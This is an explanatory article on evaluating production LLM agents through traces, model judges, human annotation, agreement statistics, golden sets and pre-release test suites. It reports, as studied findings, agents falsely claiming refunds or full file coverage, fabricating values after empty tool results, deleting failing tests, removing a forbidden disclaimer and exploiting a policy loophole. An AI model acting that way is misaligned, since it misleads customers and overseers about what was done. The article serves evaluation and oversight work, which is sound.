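# Evaluating language-model agents in production: model graders, human annotation, monitoring and controlled experiments

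## Deployed agents, their traces and the errors a grader can make

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model works on a task in a loop. The model calls tools, such as a database search or a payment system, reads what they return and picks the next step, until it finishes the task or hands it to a person. Companies use agents to write software, research questions and answer customers. Agent evaluation means finding out whether an agent does its job and whether a change, such as a new model or a reworded instruction, made it better or worse. Evaluators have people label past runs, test new versions before release, use language models to grade other models, monitor live traffic and run randomised experiments on users. A single headline score usually summarises the results. The blogger leehanchung, in *Hidden Technical Debt of AI Systems*, calls such scores "the artifacts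 left behind by a much larger system".

### A shop's support agent

A language model on its own takes in text and puts out text. It keeps no memory between calls and stops after one answer, as Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) explains. The harness is the software around the model that provides memory and lets it continue past one answer. According to Macedo's *What makes a harness a harness* (2026), a harness must run the loop, give the model tools, manage which text the model receives at each step, and contain at least one control that works whether or not the model follows its instructions. Engineers use these terms differently, and some keep "scaffolding" for the instructions and tool descriptions and "harness" for the code that runs the loop. An "evaluation harness" is separate software that runs tests.

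The broad sense is the useful one for evaluation. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a source-code study of eleven coding agents, traces the formula "agent = model + harness" to articles from early 2026 by Trivedy of LangChain, a company that makes software for building agents. In practice, as Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* explains, a test of an agent therefore measures the model and the harness together. A team that swaps the model and rewrites the tool descriptions in the same week cannot tell which change affected the score.

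An online shop's support agent might have four tools, which let it look up an order, read the returns policy, issue a refund of up to $100, and pass the conversation to a member of staff. The harness enforces the limit, so a refund request for $140 fails whatever the model writes. Amazon Web Services added refund-processing agents to its customer-service software in late November 2026, according to PYMNTS's *AWS Launches AI Agents That Predict Returns and Process Refunds* (2026). Nubank, a bank with more than 100 million users, runs support agents for card deliveries, debts and credit limits. In *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale*, its engineers Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues (2026) distinguish an agent, in which the model chooses the order of the steps, from a workflow, in which a developer fixes the order beforehand. Two customers with the same complaint can therefore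 lead an agent to take different steps.

Suppose a customer writes that a $64 lamp arrived broken. The model outputs a structured request to look up the order, and the harness executes the request and adds the result to the model's input. The model then requests the returns policy, requests a $64 refund, receives the payment system's reply and writes a confirmation to the customer. The trace, also called a transcript or trajectory, is the full record of that run, including messages, tool calls, results, timing and cost. leehanchung recommends also recording the versions of the model and harness, and a pointer to whatever each step changed, because without them nobody can replay a run or compare it fairly with another.

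The outcome is the state of the world after the run. In this case, it is whether the shop's payment database contains a $64 refund for that order. In a similar example from Anthropic, an agent may end by saying it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database.

In testing, a task is a test case with a fixed starting point and a criterion for success, and a trial is one attempt at it. Evaluators run several trials per task because the agent may pass one and fail the next with nothing changed. Offline evaluation uses stored or simulated cases and involves no real users. It is safe and repeatable, but the cases may not resemble what customers ask. Online evaluation measures the agent on live traffic, which contains real questions but no reference answers.

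### Why the final reply is not enough

The easiest way to grade the shop's support agent is to read its last message. That was reasonable for chatbots that only answered questions, because the answer was all they produced. The support agent's job is to make a change in the payment database, and its last message only describes that change.

Such reports are often false when a run has gone wrong. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, examined 9,876 runs by models from eight families on tau2-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer-service conversations that compares the final database state with the correct one. Among the failed runs, the closing message claimed a completed action in 45% of airline cases and 47% of retail cases. For example, an agent told a traveller that $686 had been refunded to their card when the database had no record of the refund. About 22% of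 runs in each of these two domains failed, so roughly one in ten of all conversations ended with a false claim that an action was complete. Advani sorted the closing messages by pattern matching, and a hand check of 200 agreed with the sorting in 91.5% of cases, which is good enough for a rate of this size.

In tau2-bench's telecom domain the share was 3%, possibly because the simulated customer there can check the result independently. But this is one domain with 15 such cases, and it also differs from the others in other ways. The shop's customers cannot look into the payment database, so they find out about a problem when the money fails to arrive.

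Newer models still have this problem. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked agents built on twelve models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, to review every file in a collection, then compared the agents' reports with their traces. In 67.9% of the runs, the agent left at least one file unopened, even though reading a single line counted as opening a file. In 80.4% of those incomplete reviews, the agent either claimed full coverage or did not mention the gap in its report. Reviewing files is very different from answering customers, so these percentages do not apply to the shop. However, the shop can use the same method of comparing an agent's reply with its trace, which does not require guessing the agent's intentions.

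A second kind of error occurs when a tool returns no data and the agent answers anyway. For example, a customer asks how much they will be refunded for an order, the lookup returns an empty list, and the agent answers "$42.50". The reply looks complete, and only the trace contains the empty list. *The Semantic Training Gap* (2026) reports a case from the development of a factory analytics system. Asked about defects at a bonding station, the agent made up a plausible identifier for the station, and the query matched no rows. The agent took the empty result to mean there were no defects and reported excellent quality.

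How often this happens depends heavily on how the tool fails. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) had a model call a tool and returned an unusable result every time. They counted an answer as dishonest if the model stated a value the result could not support or gave a false excuse for refusing.

- Over all failure types, 14.1% of answers were dishonest.
- When the tool reported success but returned no data, the figure was 8.1%.
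- When the tool reported success and a redaction mark stood in place of the value, it was 45.3%.
- When the tool reported an error, it was zero.

The main model was Gemini 2.5 Flash, a small model by current standards, and the tools were stubs, so the pattern deserves more weight than the exact rates. It suggests that the shop's harness should probably return an explicit error when an order lookup finds nothing. Changing the prompt can also help. When Sethi and colleagues told the model to write a status line, OK or FAILED, before each answer, the dishonest share fell to 0.87%.

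Checking only the outcome misses a different kind of error, so evaluators need the trace as well. An agent might refund the right amount without first confirming who is asking, which leaves the database looking correct but breaks the shop's rules. leehanchung gives the example of a coding agent whose patch passes the tests only because the agent deleted the ones it could not pass.

### Graders and their errors

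A grader is anything that scores a run. A code grader performs a fixed check, such as querying a database for a refund of the right amount on the right order. A model grader, usually called a judge or LLM-as-a-judge, is a language model that reads the run and scores it against a rubric, the written criteria for a good result. A human grader also applies a rubric but costs far more per run. Evaluators commonly use careful human graders' scores to check the other graders.

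One task can use several graders. In a sample refund task from Anthropic, code checks that the refund went through, that the agent verified the customer's identity, that the amount was at most 100 and that the conversation took no more than ten turns. A judge decides whether the agent showed empathy and explained the resolution clearly.

Every grader makes mistakes, and the usual way of counting them leaves out a lot of information about them. Suppose thorough checking has shown that 100 of the shop's 1,000 conversations failed. A judge reads all 1,000 and flags those it classifies as failures.

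| | Judge flags it | Judge passes it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation failed | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Conversation went well | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 105 | 895 | 1,000 |

Failure is the positive class here, the outcome the judge is supposed to detect. Sensitivity is the share of real failures that the judge flags, 60 of 100, or 0.60. Specificity is the share of good conversations that it passes, 855 of 900, or 0.95. Precision is the share of flags that are right, 60 of 105, or 57%, so staff who review the flagged conversations spend a little under half their effort on good ones. Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are right, 915 of 1,000, or 91.5%.

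The last figure is less impressive than it sounds, because a grader that never flags anything would be right about all 900 good conversations and score 90%. The judge scores only 1.5 percentage points higher, even though it finds 60 broken conversations and the other grader would find none.

Youden's J avoids this problem. It is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, so the judge scores 0.60 + 0.95 − 1 = 0.55. The grader that never flags has a sensitivity of 0 and a specificity of 1, so it scores 0. A grader that flags at random also scores 0, whatever its flagging rate, because it is equally likely to flag good and bad conversations. A perfect grader scores 1, and a negative score means the grader is more likely to flag a good conversation than a bad one.

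J also stays at 0.55 when the agent improves, provided the judge's sensitivity and specificity don't change. If failures drop to 20 in 1,000 conversations, the judge flags 12 of them, along with 49 good conversations. Its precision falls from 57% to about 20%, and its accuracy is 94.3%, which is now lower than the 98% it would get by never flagging anything.

Luo and Gao (2026), in *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents*, use J under the name "net detection rate" to track judges at Meta, and they give a second reason for it. The share of conversations a judge flags is, on average,

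flagged share = false-alarm rate + J × true failure rate,

where the false-alarm rate is 1 minus specificity. For the shop that comes to 0.05 + 0.55 × 0.10 = 0.105, the 105 flags in the table. If an improvement to the agent cuts the true failure rate from 10% to 6%, the flagged share goes from 10.5% to 8.3%. A gain of four points shows up as 2.2. J is the factor by which the judge shrinks every real change, as long as its error rates stay the same.

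A J of 0.55 is realistic. When Luo and Gao first audited a set of judges that had been in production for over a year, J was −0.022, no better than chance, for an important kind of failure: those the agent had the information to avoid. After repeated rounds of correction, it reached 0.550. The human review process scored 0.611 in the same audit, so human reviewers make errors too.

A report has to state which class is positive. With success as the positive class, the same judge would have a sensitivity of 0.95, a specificity of 0.60 and a precision of 96%, though J would still be 0.55. J also gives sensitivity and specificity equal weight, however many conversations each is based on. With 100 failures and 900 good conversations, one missed failure lowers J as much as nine false alarms do, which may not suit the shop. A different judge, with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.60 when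 failure is the positive class, would also have a J of 0.55, but it would catch 95 of the 100 failures and raise 360 false alarms. Whether that is better depends on what a missed refund costs and how many people are free to read flagged conversations.

### How the parts feed one another

All of these figures assume that somebody already knows which 100 conversations failed. Evaluators must find this out from databases where those can show whether a conversation failed, and otherwise have people read and label the traces. Runs with especially careful labels form a golden set, which evaluators use to test new annotators and judges. Runs labelled by both people and the judge form a calibration set, which evaluators use to estimate the judge's sensitivity and specificity. Recurring failures become tasks in the offline test suite.

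A judge that has passed its own tests can grade many more runs than staff could read, offline on each new version and online on live traffic. Monitoring finds conversations unlike any in the test suite, and leehanchung recommends labelling these and adding representative ones to the tests for the next release. Gupta and colleagues report that Nubank releases a new version to customers only if its offline scores hold steady or improve. Nubank then runs an A/B test, which randomly assigns users to two versions and compares the results, and uses the outcome to guide the next round of changes. If a version scores better offline but makes no difference to customers, that is a reason to doubt the tests or the judge.

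Disagreements between graders can show what needs fixing. In the system that Luo and Gao built, a model judge and a person label each sampled conversation separately, and a more senior reviewer settles the cases where they differ. Resolving a disagreement may mean correcting the label, clarifying the guideline or revising the judge.

Errors spread through the same steps. If the shop's annotators accept polite announcements of refunds without checking the payment database, failed runs enter the golden set as successes. Engineers then tune the judge to agree with those labels, and the measured failure rate falls even though the refunds have not been paid.

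## Annotation rounds, in which people read and label traces

Most companies with an agent in production have people check its work. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026) surveyed practitioners in the second half of 2025, and 31 of those with a live or pilot system answered a question about how they evaluate it. Of these, 74% relied on people, 52% on model judges and 42% on fixed rules, and 39% used judges and people together. The sample is small and a year old, and the 74% includes engineers who approve an agent's proposed actions before anything happens, as well as experts who label runs afterwards. The study also interviewed 20 teams, and every team that used a judge had people review some of its verdicts, typically those with low reported confidence plus a random share of the rest.

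Teams that label past runs usually work in rounds. In each round, they first read traces to learn how the agent fails, a step called error analysis, before deciding what to measure. They then turn their findings into a rubric and label traces with it. The most detailed practical guide is hamel.dev's *AI Evals*, in which Hamel Husain and Shreya Shankar answer questions from the more than 5,000 engineers and product managers they have taught. They present their advice as opinion. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends much the same procedure because it lets anyone later retrace how a team got from its traces to its measurements. It also notes that no controlled result shows that the procedure improves an agent.

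### One round, step by step

The shop cannot read all its support conversations, so it has to sample them. A random sample resembles the traffic but can miss rare failures. If something goes wrong in one conversation in a hundred, a random hundred has a 37% chance of containing no example of it. Teams therefore add conversations that look suspicious, such as those that are very long, have many tool calls, or that a classifier flagged or customers complained about. Each of these signals misses some failures. Complaints, for instance, miss the customers who gave up quietly. hamel.dev advises keeping some random traces in every batch for this reason. Only the random traces can also show how common a failure is, since the team chose the others for looking bad.

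An annotator then reads each trace in full and writes a free note on what went wrong, for example "customer gave two order numbers, agent checked only the first and refunded the wrong lamp". Categories come later, because a reader with a checklist tends to look for what is on it. The note should cover anything that makes the product worse, even if the model is not at fault. In one of hamel.dev's examples, a support agent tells a customer that an order has shipped but has no tool for fetching the tracking link. The annotator also needs to see the outcome, which for the shop means seeing the payment record next to the conversation to check whether a refund was made.

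One early mistake usually causes several later ones. An agent that opens the wrong order will also quote the wrong amount and send the wrong confirmation, and noting all three errors would exaggerate the problem. hamel.dev's rule for beginners is to note the first failure. In *AgentRx* (Barke, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), annotators followed a stricter rule. They marked every failure in a run and then identified the critical one, the earliest from which the agent never recovered. They found 295 failures in 44 failed runs of Magentic-One, a system of several cooperating agents. The two rules can point to different steps. In one run, the system got past an early error by switching from its web-browsing agent to its file-reading agent, and failed for good only later, when it made up a file path. An annotator following the first-failure rule would have noted the early error, even though it did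 no lasting harm.

Next, the team groups its notes into failure types, often five to ten of them, and counts each type. Barke and colleagues ran GPT-4o on 115 simulated retail tasks and sorted the 39 failed runs they analysed by critical failure:

| Critical failure | Runs |
|---|---|
| The user's request was incomplete | 13 |
| The agent broke an instruction, a policy or its plan | 8 |
| The agent misread a tool's output | 8 |
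| The agent misunderstood the user's goal | 6 |
| No tool existed for the request | 2 |
| The agent invented information | 1 |
| A system was unreachable | 1 |

GPT-4o is an old model, and a current agent would probably have a different mix of failures. The mix also varies between agents. In the Magentic-One runs, misread tool output accounted for about a third of the critical failures, and incomplete requests accounted for none. A team that borrows another team's list of failures may therefore spend its effort on problems it does not have. Counting also shows which problems need no further measurement. If the shop's agent keeps refunding without asking which of two orders the customer means, the team should first add an instruction to ask to the prompt and see whether the problem goes away.

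hamel.dev suggests reading at least 30 traces unaided, then working through a pool of roughly 100 and continuing until new traces stop revealing new failure types or changing the old ones. Qualitative researchers call this stopping point saturation. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* notes that nobody has tested the figure of 100. Saturation is a better guide than a fixed number, but it also depends on the sample, because a team that reads only complaints will stop finding new failure types while others remain in the traffic.

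The failure types then become a rubric. Barke and colleagues wrote a few yes/no questions for each of their nine categories. *How Evals and Prompts Shape Agent Behavior* (Bhateja and Bump, 2026) describes a rubric from YouTube Ads in which raters judge separately whether an ad is accurate, whether it is safe for the brand and whether the agent did what it was supposed to, and explain each verdict. An ad can pass on brand safety and still be inaccurate, which a single verdict would hide. Separate verdicts also guard against a habit that *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) found in people who graded model answers over three rounds. These graders reduced a long list of criteria to a few overall impressions and treated length and the number of references as signs of quality.

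Two or more annotators now label the same traces with the rubric, without seeing one another's labels. For each disagreement, they ask which part of the rubric caused it and what rule would have settled it. They add the rule, with an example, and relabel the traces it affects. If they still disagree, a domain expert decides and records the reason. At YouTube Ads, raters raised cases that the rubric did not cover, and the team found that its own members disagreed about whether these should pass. Bhateja and Bump therefore advise against hiring a large pool of raters while the agent and the rubric are still changing every week.

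Then the round starts again with fresh traces. The rule of thumb on hamel.dev is to review at least 100 every two to four weeks, and always after changing the model or making major changes to the prompt.

### Why the criteria shift

A rubric may need revision because its wording is vague, or because people change their minds about what a good output is while reading outputs. Shankar and colleagues (2024) named the second problem "criteria drift" in *Who Validates the Validators?* They watched nine practitioners build automated checks for a model that picked out up to three well-known people or things from each of 100 tweets. The participants graded outputs thumbs up or thumbs down, while a tool, EvalGen, generated candidate checks and kept those that best matched the grades.

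Five of the nine participants changed their criteria. They added new ones when they saw kinds of bad output they had not foreseen, and they reinterpreted old ones. Two participants started by failing any output that contained something other than a proper noun. After seeing how much the outputs varied, both wanted to require only that most of the items be proper nouns. Another participant noticed that the model sometimes copied "#Nike" from a tweet and sometimes wrote "Nike", and had to decide whether the second was acceptable, which few people would think to write a rule about in advance. Although the participants needed criteria to grade outputs, they had to grade some before they could work out what those criteria were.

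Shankar and colleagues doubt that participants would have settled on fixed criteria if they had had more than the 40 minutes with the tool that sessions allowed. Participants had adapted their criteria to the outputs they saw, so a new model that made new kinds of mistakes would lead them to revise the criteria again. The researchers compare this to teachers who revise a marking scheme once they see which errors are common, and then regrade the earlier papers. A study of nine people doing one small task is weak evidence of how often criteria drift happens. But an agent's run is much longer than the list of three names in that task and can go wrong in more ways, so there is little reason to expect less drift when people label agent traces.

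Drift may mean that annotators have learned something or that they have become more lenient, and the proper-noun case could be either. Suppose the shop's agent asks for the order number twice in nearly every conversation. Annotators get used to it and stop failing conversations for it, so the measured failure rate drops even though customers are no better served. To find out whether the agent improved, the shop has to relabel some older traces under the current rubric and compare the results with labels for recent traces made under the same rubric. This requires recording the rubric version with every label.

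Refusing to change the grading standard is also a problem, because the labels then agree with one another but reflect a standard the annotator no longer holds. One of Shankar's participants twice gave a bad grade to an output that seemed fine, just to stay consistent with earlier grades.

### One expert or several, pass/fail or a scale

If criteria are this personal, a company has to decide whose to use. hamel.dev recommends that most small and medium-sized companies give one domain expert, a "benevolent dictator", the final say. For a legal product this would be a lawyer, and for the shop perhaps the head of customer service. This keeps disagreements from stalling the work, and someone inside the company learns first-hand how the agent fails. hamel.dev also argues that if a company needs five experts to judge one conversation, its product is probably too broad.

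A single expert is less consistent than this arrangement assumes. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) had 63 researchers rate the same research idea twice, typically about three weeks apart, without telling them that one idea would be repeated. The intraclass correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.59, where 1 would mean identical scores. The average rose by only 0.44 points on a scale from 0 to 10, which could be chance, so people's scores had mostly moved in different directions. Zhang and colleagues had also tuned a model to select ideas that fitted the first ratings. Its selections seemed to improve, but the improvement disappeared once they corrected for the change in raters' scores for the repeated idea. Judging the promise of a research idea is far harder than checking whether a refund arrived, so the shop's expert should be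 more consistent. The shop can check this by putting twenty old traces back into the expert's queue without saying so.

The other difficulty is individual taste, which on some tasks affects ratings far more than the choice of model does. In *Two Emojis of Difference* (2026), three annotators rated the emojis that language models had chosen for 290 sentences. Differences between annotators accounted for 22.1% of the variation in the ratings, and differences between models accounted for 0.7%. Removing one annotator could change which model ranked first, and Claude 3 Haiku ranked anywhere from first to last depending on who was left out. Adding sentences would not have helped. With 290 sentences, a reliable ranking would have required 27 annotators.

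Researchers at Google reached a similar result for judgments of toxicity and safety. Korn and Welty (2026), in *Building better AI benchmarks*, simulated thousands of ways to allocate a rating budget and found that one to five raters per item are often too few, and that capturing the range of opinion often takes more than ten. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, argue that even these estimates are too optimistic because they treat every rating as independent, although the same person usually rates many items. When they simulated one toxicity dataset with a separate group of raters for each batch of comments, they needed 2,500 ratings, rather than 500, to distinguish a model's accuracy from that of a deliberately worsened copy.

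These findings conflict with hamel.dev's advice less than they seem to. Korn and Welty also found that labelling more items helps more than adding raters if the aim is only to match the majority verdict. Whether the shop's agent verified the customer's identity doesn't depend on who is reading, so one careful expert with access to the database is more useful than ten raters without it. One expert's label for whether an apology sounded sincere, however, records that person's taste, because the answer depends on the reader. Most of the shop's criteria are factual, but a second person should still label part of the sample to show whether anyone besides the expert can apply the rubric. If a colleague can't, a judge that works from the same text probably can't either.

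hamel.dev also argues for pass/fail labels over scales such as 1 to 5. Annotators disagree about what separates a 3 from a 4, and they retreat to the middle when unsure. Where quality comes in degrees, the guide suggests several small pass/fail checks, such as whether each of five expected facts appears in the answer. It also holds that scales need larger samples to detect a difference. That is true only if people use the scale inconsistently, since collapsing a reliable five-point score into pass or fail throws information away. Zhang's raters suggest that inconsistency is common. One person's overall score had to move by about 4.4 points out of 10 before the change clearly exceeded the noise. But their ratings on three- and four-point scales were unstable too, so a shorter scale is no guarantee of better labels.

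A participant in Shankar's study objected that failure is a spectrum, because some criteria must always hold while others can occasionally fail. With pass/fail labels, the shop can still weigh criteria differently. It can require every refund to stay within the limit but accept that 5% of replies are too long. Scales make more sense for qualities such as tone, where the shop might want to know that replies have improved from poor to tolerable even if none are good yet. For most other criteria, a pass/fail verdict with a written explanation is easier to act on than a score of 3.

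### Cohen's kappa, and what agreement leaves out

Once two people have labelled the same traces, the obvious measure is how often they agree. Suppose annotators A and B each label 100 of the shop's conversations:

| | B fails it | B passes it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fails it | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| A passes it | 10 | 80 | 90 |
| Total | 15 | 85 | 100 |

They agree on 85 of 100, which sounds good. But both pass most conversations, so they would often agree even if they labelled at random. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

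kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Chance agreement is how often two annotators would agree if each kept their overall failure rate but assigned labels at random. Both would fail a conversation 0.10 × 0.15 = 1.5% of the time and both would pass it 0.90 × 0.85 = 76.5% of the time, for a total of 78%. Kappa is therefore (0.85 − 0.78) / (1 − 0.78) = 0.07 / 0.22, or 0.32. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance, so these annotators achieved about a third of the possible agreement beyond chance.

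Kappa depends on how common failures are. If A had failed 50 conversations and B 55, with 45 in common, they would still disagree on 15, but chance agreement would be only 50% and kappa would be 0.70. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), a study of 20,574 coding sessions, reports plain percentage agreement because very uneven categories can lower kappa even when annotators agree at high rates. For the shop, the low kappa is a useful warning, because the annotators agreed on only five of the 20 conversations that at least one of them failed. The 85% agreement comes almost entirely from conversations in which neither saw a problem. Publishing the whole table avoids having to choose between the two figures, since readers can calculate either.

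Cohen's kappa is meant for two fixed annotators who both label every item. Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, points out that few agent evaluations have this setup. A company may have a dozen reviewers who take conversations from a shared queue, so some conversations get two labels, some get three, and the pairs of reviewers keep changing. Krippendorff's alpha handles this because it accepts any number of annotators and allows missing labels. It is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance, which is calculated from all annotators' labels pooled together. On an ordered scale, alpha can also count a 1 against a 5 as a worse disagreement than a 4 against a 5, whereas plain kappa treats both disagreements equally. For the table above, alpha is also 0.32.

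The threshold for acceptable agreement is partly a convention. A widely used scale from behavioural science calls values above 0.21 "fair" and values above 0.61 "substantial", but Caban argues that this scale has no authority over AI evaluation. He proposes an alpha of at least 0.67 for exploratory work and 0.80 where the labels are used to decide whether a system goes live. Agreement among the shop's annotators is far below both. Of the 55 papers on agent evaluation that Caban hand-picked, 26 gave no chance-corrected statistic. High agreement is possible on agent traces. In the study by Barke and colleagues, three annotators reached an average pairwise kappa of about 0.9 on 30 failed runs, using a detailed checklist and spending more than 20 minutes on each run.

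A high kappa shows that annotators apply the rubric in the same way, but they can all be making the same mistakes. If two annotators both believe the agent whenever it says it has issued a refund, they will both pass every conversation in which that claim is false. Agreement can even fall as labels improve, as Luo and Gao observed at Meta. For example, if ten of 100 conversations failed, two annotators who pass everything agree 100% of the time but find no failures. If they are then trained until each finds seven of the ten, with five in common, their agreement drops to 96%. To check whether labels are correct, a team needs to compare them with a more reliable reference.

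### Golden sets and Meta's review queue

A golden set serves this purpose because its labels have been checked further, for example by several experts with a settled rubric and access to the database. A new annotator labels the traces without seeing the answers, and the team calculates the annotator's sensitivity and specificity as it would for a judge. Bhateja and Bump recommend starting with a few core tasks, adding difficult cases as they appear, and including cases that test whether the agent refrained from something forbidden. In their example, an agent noticed a legal disclaimer in an advertisement and removed it, although its instructions said never to do so.

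A small golden set gives only a rough estimate of how well an annotator catches failures. If an annotator catches 12 of 20 known failures, the estimated sensitivity is 0.60, but the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.39 to 0.78. Since most of the shop's conversations go well, the set needs far more failures than a random sample would contain. It also goes out of date, because new products and policies make old labels wrong and a new model makes mistakes that the old cases do not cover.

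Luo and Gao describe how Meta uses golden sets to manage a large group of reviewers, who check agents that answer customers on behalf of businesses. The first reviewer labels a conversation without seeing the judge's verdict. If the two agree, their label stands; otherwise, a senior reviewer decides after seeing both labels and the judge's reasoning. The best annotators audit a sample of these decisions, and a small group of experts can overrule them.

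The first review is blind because people lean towards an answer they have already seen. In a Google study of translation quality, described in Slator's *Google Translation Evaluation 2025*, researchers planted false error marks among those that raters were reviewing. Most raters deleted the false marks, but a minority kept around 80% of them. Starting from a good automatic system's marks still improved the ratings overall, so drafts can be worth the risk. *Failure as a Process* (2026) used drafts to label 1,794 coding-agent runs totalling more than 63,000 steps. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted each annotation with supporting evidence, and two people then checked the full run and set the final labels. This makes sense when the aim is a large set of good labels. Meta also wants to measure its judge, and a reviewer who has read the judge's verdict can no longer check it independently.

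Sending only disagreements to stronger reviewers saves their time, but it leaves labels uncorrected when the judge and the first reviewer make the same mistake. Suppose the shop's judge misses 40% of failures and its reviewers miss 42%. If their mistakes are unrelated, both miss about 17 of every 100 failed conversations, and none of those 17 reaches a second reviewer. The number is higher if the same polite closing message misleads both.

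Meta mixes golden conversations into the reviewers' ordinary queue without announcing them, to measure how reviewers normally work. Reviewers who know they are being tested may read more carefully than usual. Meta also runs a golden-set test every two weeks and has reassigned reviewers more than 70 times based on the results. When measured quality falls below a set level, staff investigate both the reviewers and the judge, without assuming which is at fault.

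Luo and Gao report two recoveries after such investigations. On one product, reviewers' recall (sensitivity) for failed conversations rose from 0.58 to 0.80. On another, their recall for conversations in which the agent lacked information that the business had never supplied rose from 0.24 to 0.81. Luo and Gao describe these gains as recoveries from incidents and don't claim a controlled effect. Since staff investigate when a reading is unusually low, part of any rebound may be due to chance. The rise from 0.24 to 0.81 is probably too large to be chance alone, but it is unclear whether new guidelines, training or different reviewers caused it.

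The audits can also stop working. At Meta, the reviewers' Youden's J rose by between 0.11 and 0.16 on each of four measures over four and a half months, then stayed flat for about ten weeks. After that, the reviewers' labels no longer differed from the auditors' on any measure. Luo and Gao treat this apparent perfect score as a sign that the audit had stopped providing information about the reviewers, and they advise against reporting any figure for the reviewers from then on.

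## Test suites run before release

Labelled traces show the shop how its current agent fails, but the next version may take different steps and fail in other ways. Before a release, engineers therefore run the new version on a suite of prepared tasks that involve no real customers, and compare its results with the current version's.

### What a task contains

A task for the broken lamp might look like this:

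| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Starting state | A test database in which a customer received a $64 lamp three days ago and has had no refund |
| Instructions | The customer says the lamp arrived broken, wants the money back, and gives the order number and email address if asked |
| Success criteria | The order has one refund of $64, nothing else has changed, and the agent confirmed the customer's identity first |
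| Reference solution | A recorded run that meets all the criteria |
| Reset | A script that restores the test database before every trial |

Anthropic suggests making a task's instructions and criteria clear enough that two experts working separately would reach the same verdict. The task must also mention everything the grader checks. In an audit of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of technical computer work, one task asked for a script without naming a file path, but the tests looked for it in one particular place, so an agent could fail by saving it elsewhere.

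The reference solution proves that the task is solvable and that the graders accept a correct run. Task writers often make mistakes. Manual review of the 580 simulated service conversations in *τ-Emotion-Bench* (2026) found 101 that needed correction. Terminal-Bench (2026) repaired 28 of its 89 tasks, and one leading coding agent's score improved by 12.1%. If an agent never passes a task in many trials, Anthropic advises suspecting the task before the agent.

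Without a reset, the second trial of the lamp task would start with the lamp already refunded. Data left by earlier trials can also give an agent an unfair advantage, as it did in some of Anthropic's internal tests when Claude read the version history. Criteo's *Beyond the demo* describes how the advertising company cleans up by telling the agent to delete whatever it created. Restoring a saved copy of the database is safer because it doesn't depend on the agent under test.

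Test cases that depend on dates need similar care. Criteo found that cases written in September might no longer make sense six months later. If the shop accepts returns for 30 days, a lamp delivered on 1 June qualifies for a refund in mid-June but not in August. The test environment needs a fixed clock or a script that moves the delivery date forward.

Anthropic recommends starting with 20 to 50 tasks taken from real failures. The tasks should differ in more than wording. *A Matter of TASTE* (2026) measures coverage by the sequence of tool calls in each reference solution, so ten refund requests that need the same three calls add little coverage. The suite also needs requests that the agent should refuse, because an agent that refunded everyone would get a perfect score on a suite with only valid claims.

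### Checks written in code

Code can verify most of the lamp task. It can check that the database contains exactly one $64 refund on the order and that all other records match the starting state. It can search the trace for required tool calls, such as an order lookup before the refund. It can also add up the refunds on the order and fail the run if they exceed $100.

It is harder to check that the shop's agent confirmed the customer's identity, because the agent does this in conversation. If the shop turned this step into a tool, code could check that the agent called it before issuing the refund.

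*Evaluating AI Agents in Production*, an engineer's blog guide, distinguishes three levels of strictness for checks on tool calls. An exact match requires the listed calls and no others, in the listed order. An in-order match allows extra calls, and an any-order match requires only that the listed calls appear somewhere. An in-order match suits the lamp task because the identity check must come before the refund, but reading the returns policy twice does no harm. Anthropic has found checks on the order of tool calls too rigid, because agents often find valid routes that nobody anticipated, and says grading the result is often better. The shop should therefore check the order only where its own rules fix it, as with the identity check and the refund.

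Code-based graders can be wrong even though they give the same verdict every time. For *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues, 2026), three experts reviewed 496 runs from four benchmarks, two graded mainly by code and two by model judges. The experts disagreed with 92 of the official verdicts (18.5%). The code-based graders had wrong expected answers, accepted only one of several valid end states, or passed runs because the database had not changed. The shop's refusal tasks could have this last problem. If an agent crashes before doing anything, the database looks the same as after a correct refusal, so the check must also confirm that the agent told the customer no.

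It can be hard to tell whether a check has rejected a valid solution. In one airline task in tau2-bench, a customer wants to change a basic economy flight. Under the airline's policy, passengers can't change the flights on a basic economy booking, but they can change cabin. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 upgraded the customer to a higher cabin, where flight changes are allowed, and then changed the flights. The benchmark's expected answer was a refusal, so the run was scored as a failure.

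Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* presents this solution as "insightful (and legitimate)", but Anthropic's system card for the model describes the result as one "the policy was designed to prevent". The written policy supports either reading. When Anthropic added wording that said the aim was to prevent changes by any route, the model stopped using the workaround.

The scoring affected how the models compared. On the original airline tasks, Opus 4.5 scored 70.1% and the smaller Sonnet 4.5 scored 70.0%. On Anthropic's corrected version, they scored 87.8% and 77.4%. That version also fixed several other faults, so the loophole explains only part of the change in scores.

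Cao (2026), in *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation*, found that seven of the 50 airline tasks had more than one defensible answer. GPT-5 passed 32.1% of its trials on these seven and 64.5% on the rest, while two other models scored only about five points lower on the seven. A later release, tau3-bench, revised all seven tasks but left the policy unchanged. As a result, the correct answer is now to allow a workaround in one task and refuse it in another, though both depend on the same policy clause.

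Cao recommends fixing the policy first. The shop also has a loophole, because an agent could meet a $140 claim with refunds of $100 and $40, and the harness would allow both. Before anyone codes a check, the shop has to decide whether the $100 limit applies to each refund or each order. It can then state the rule in the policy and enforce it in the harness. Cao found that this kind of enforcement kept two ambiguities in tau2-bench's retail policy from affecting any result.

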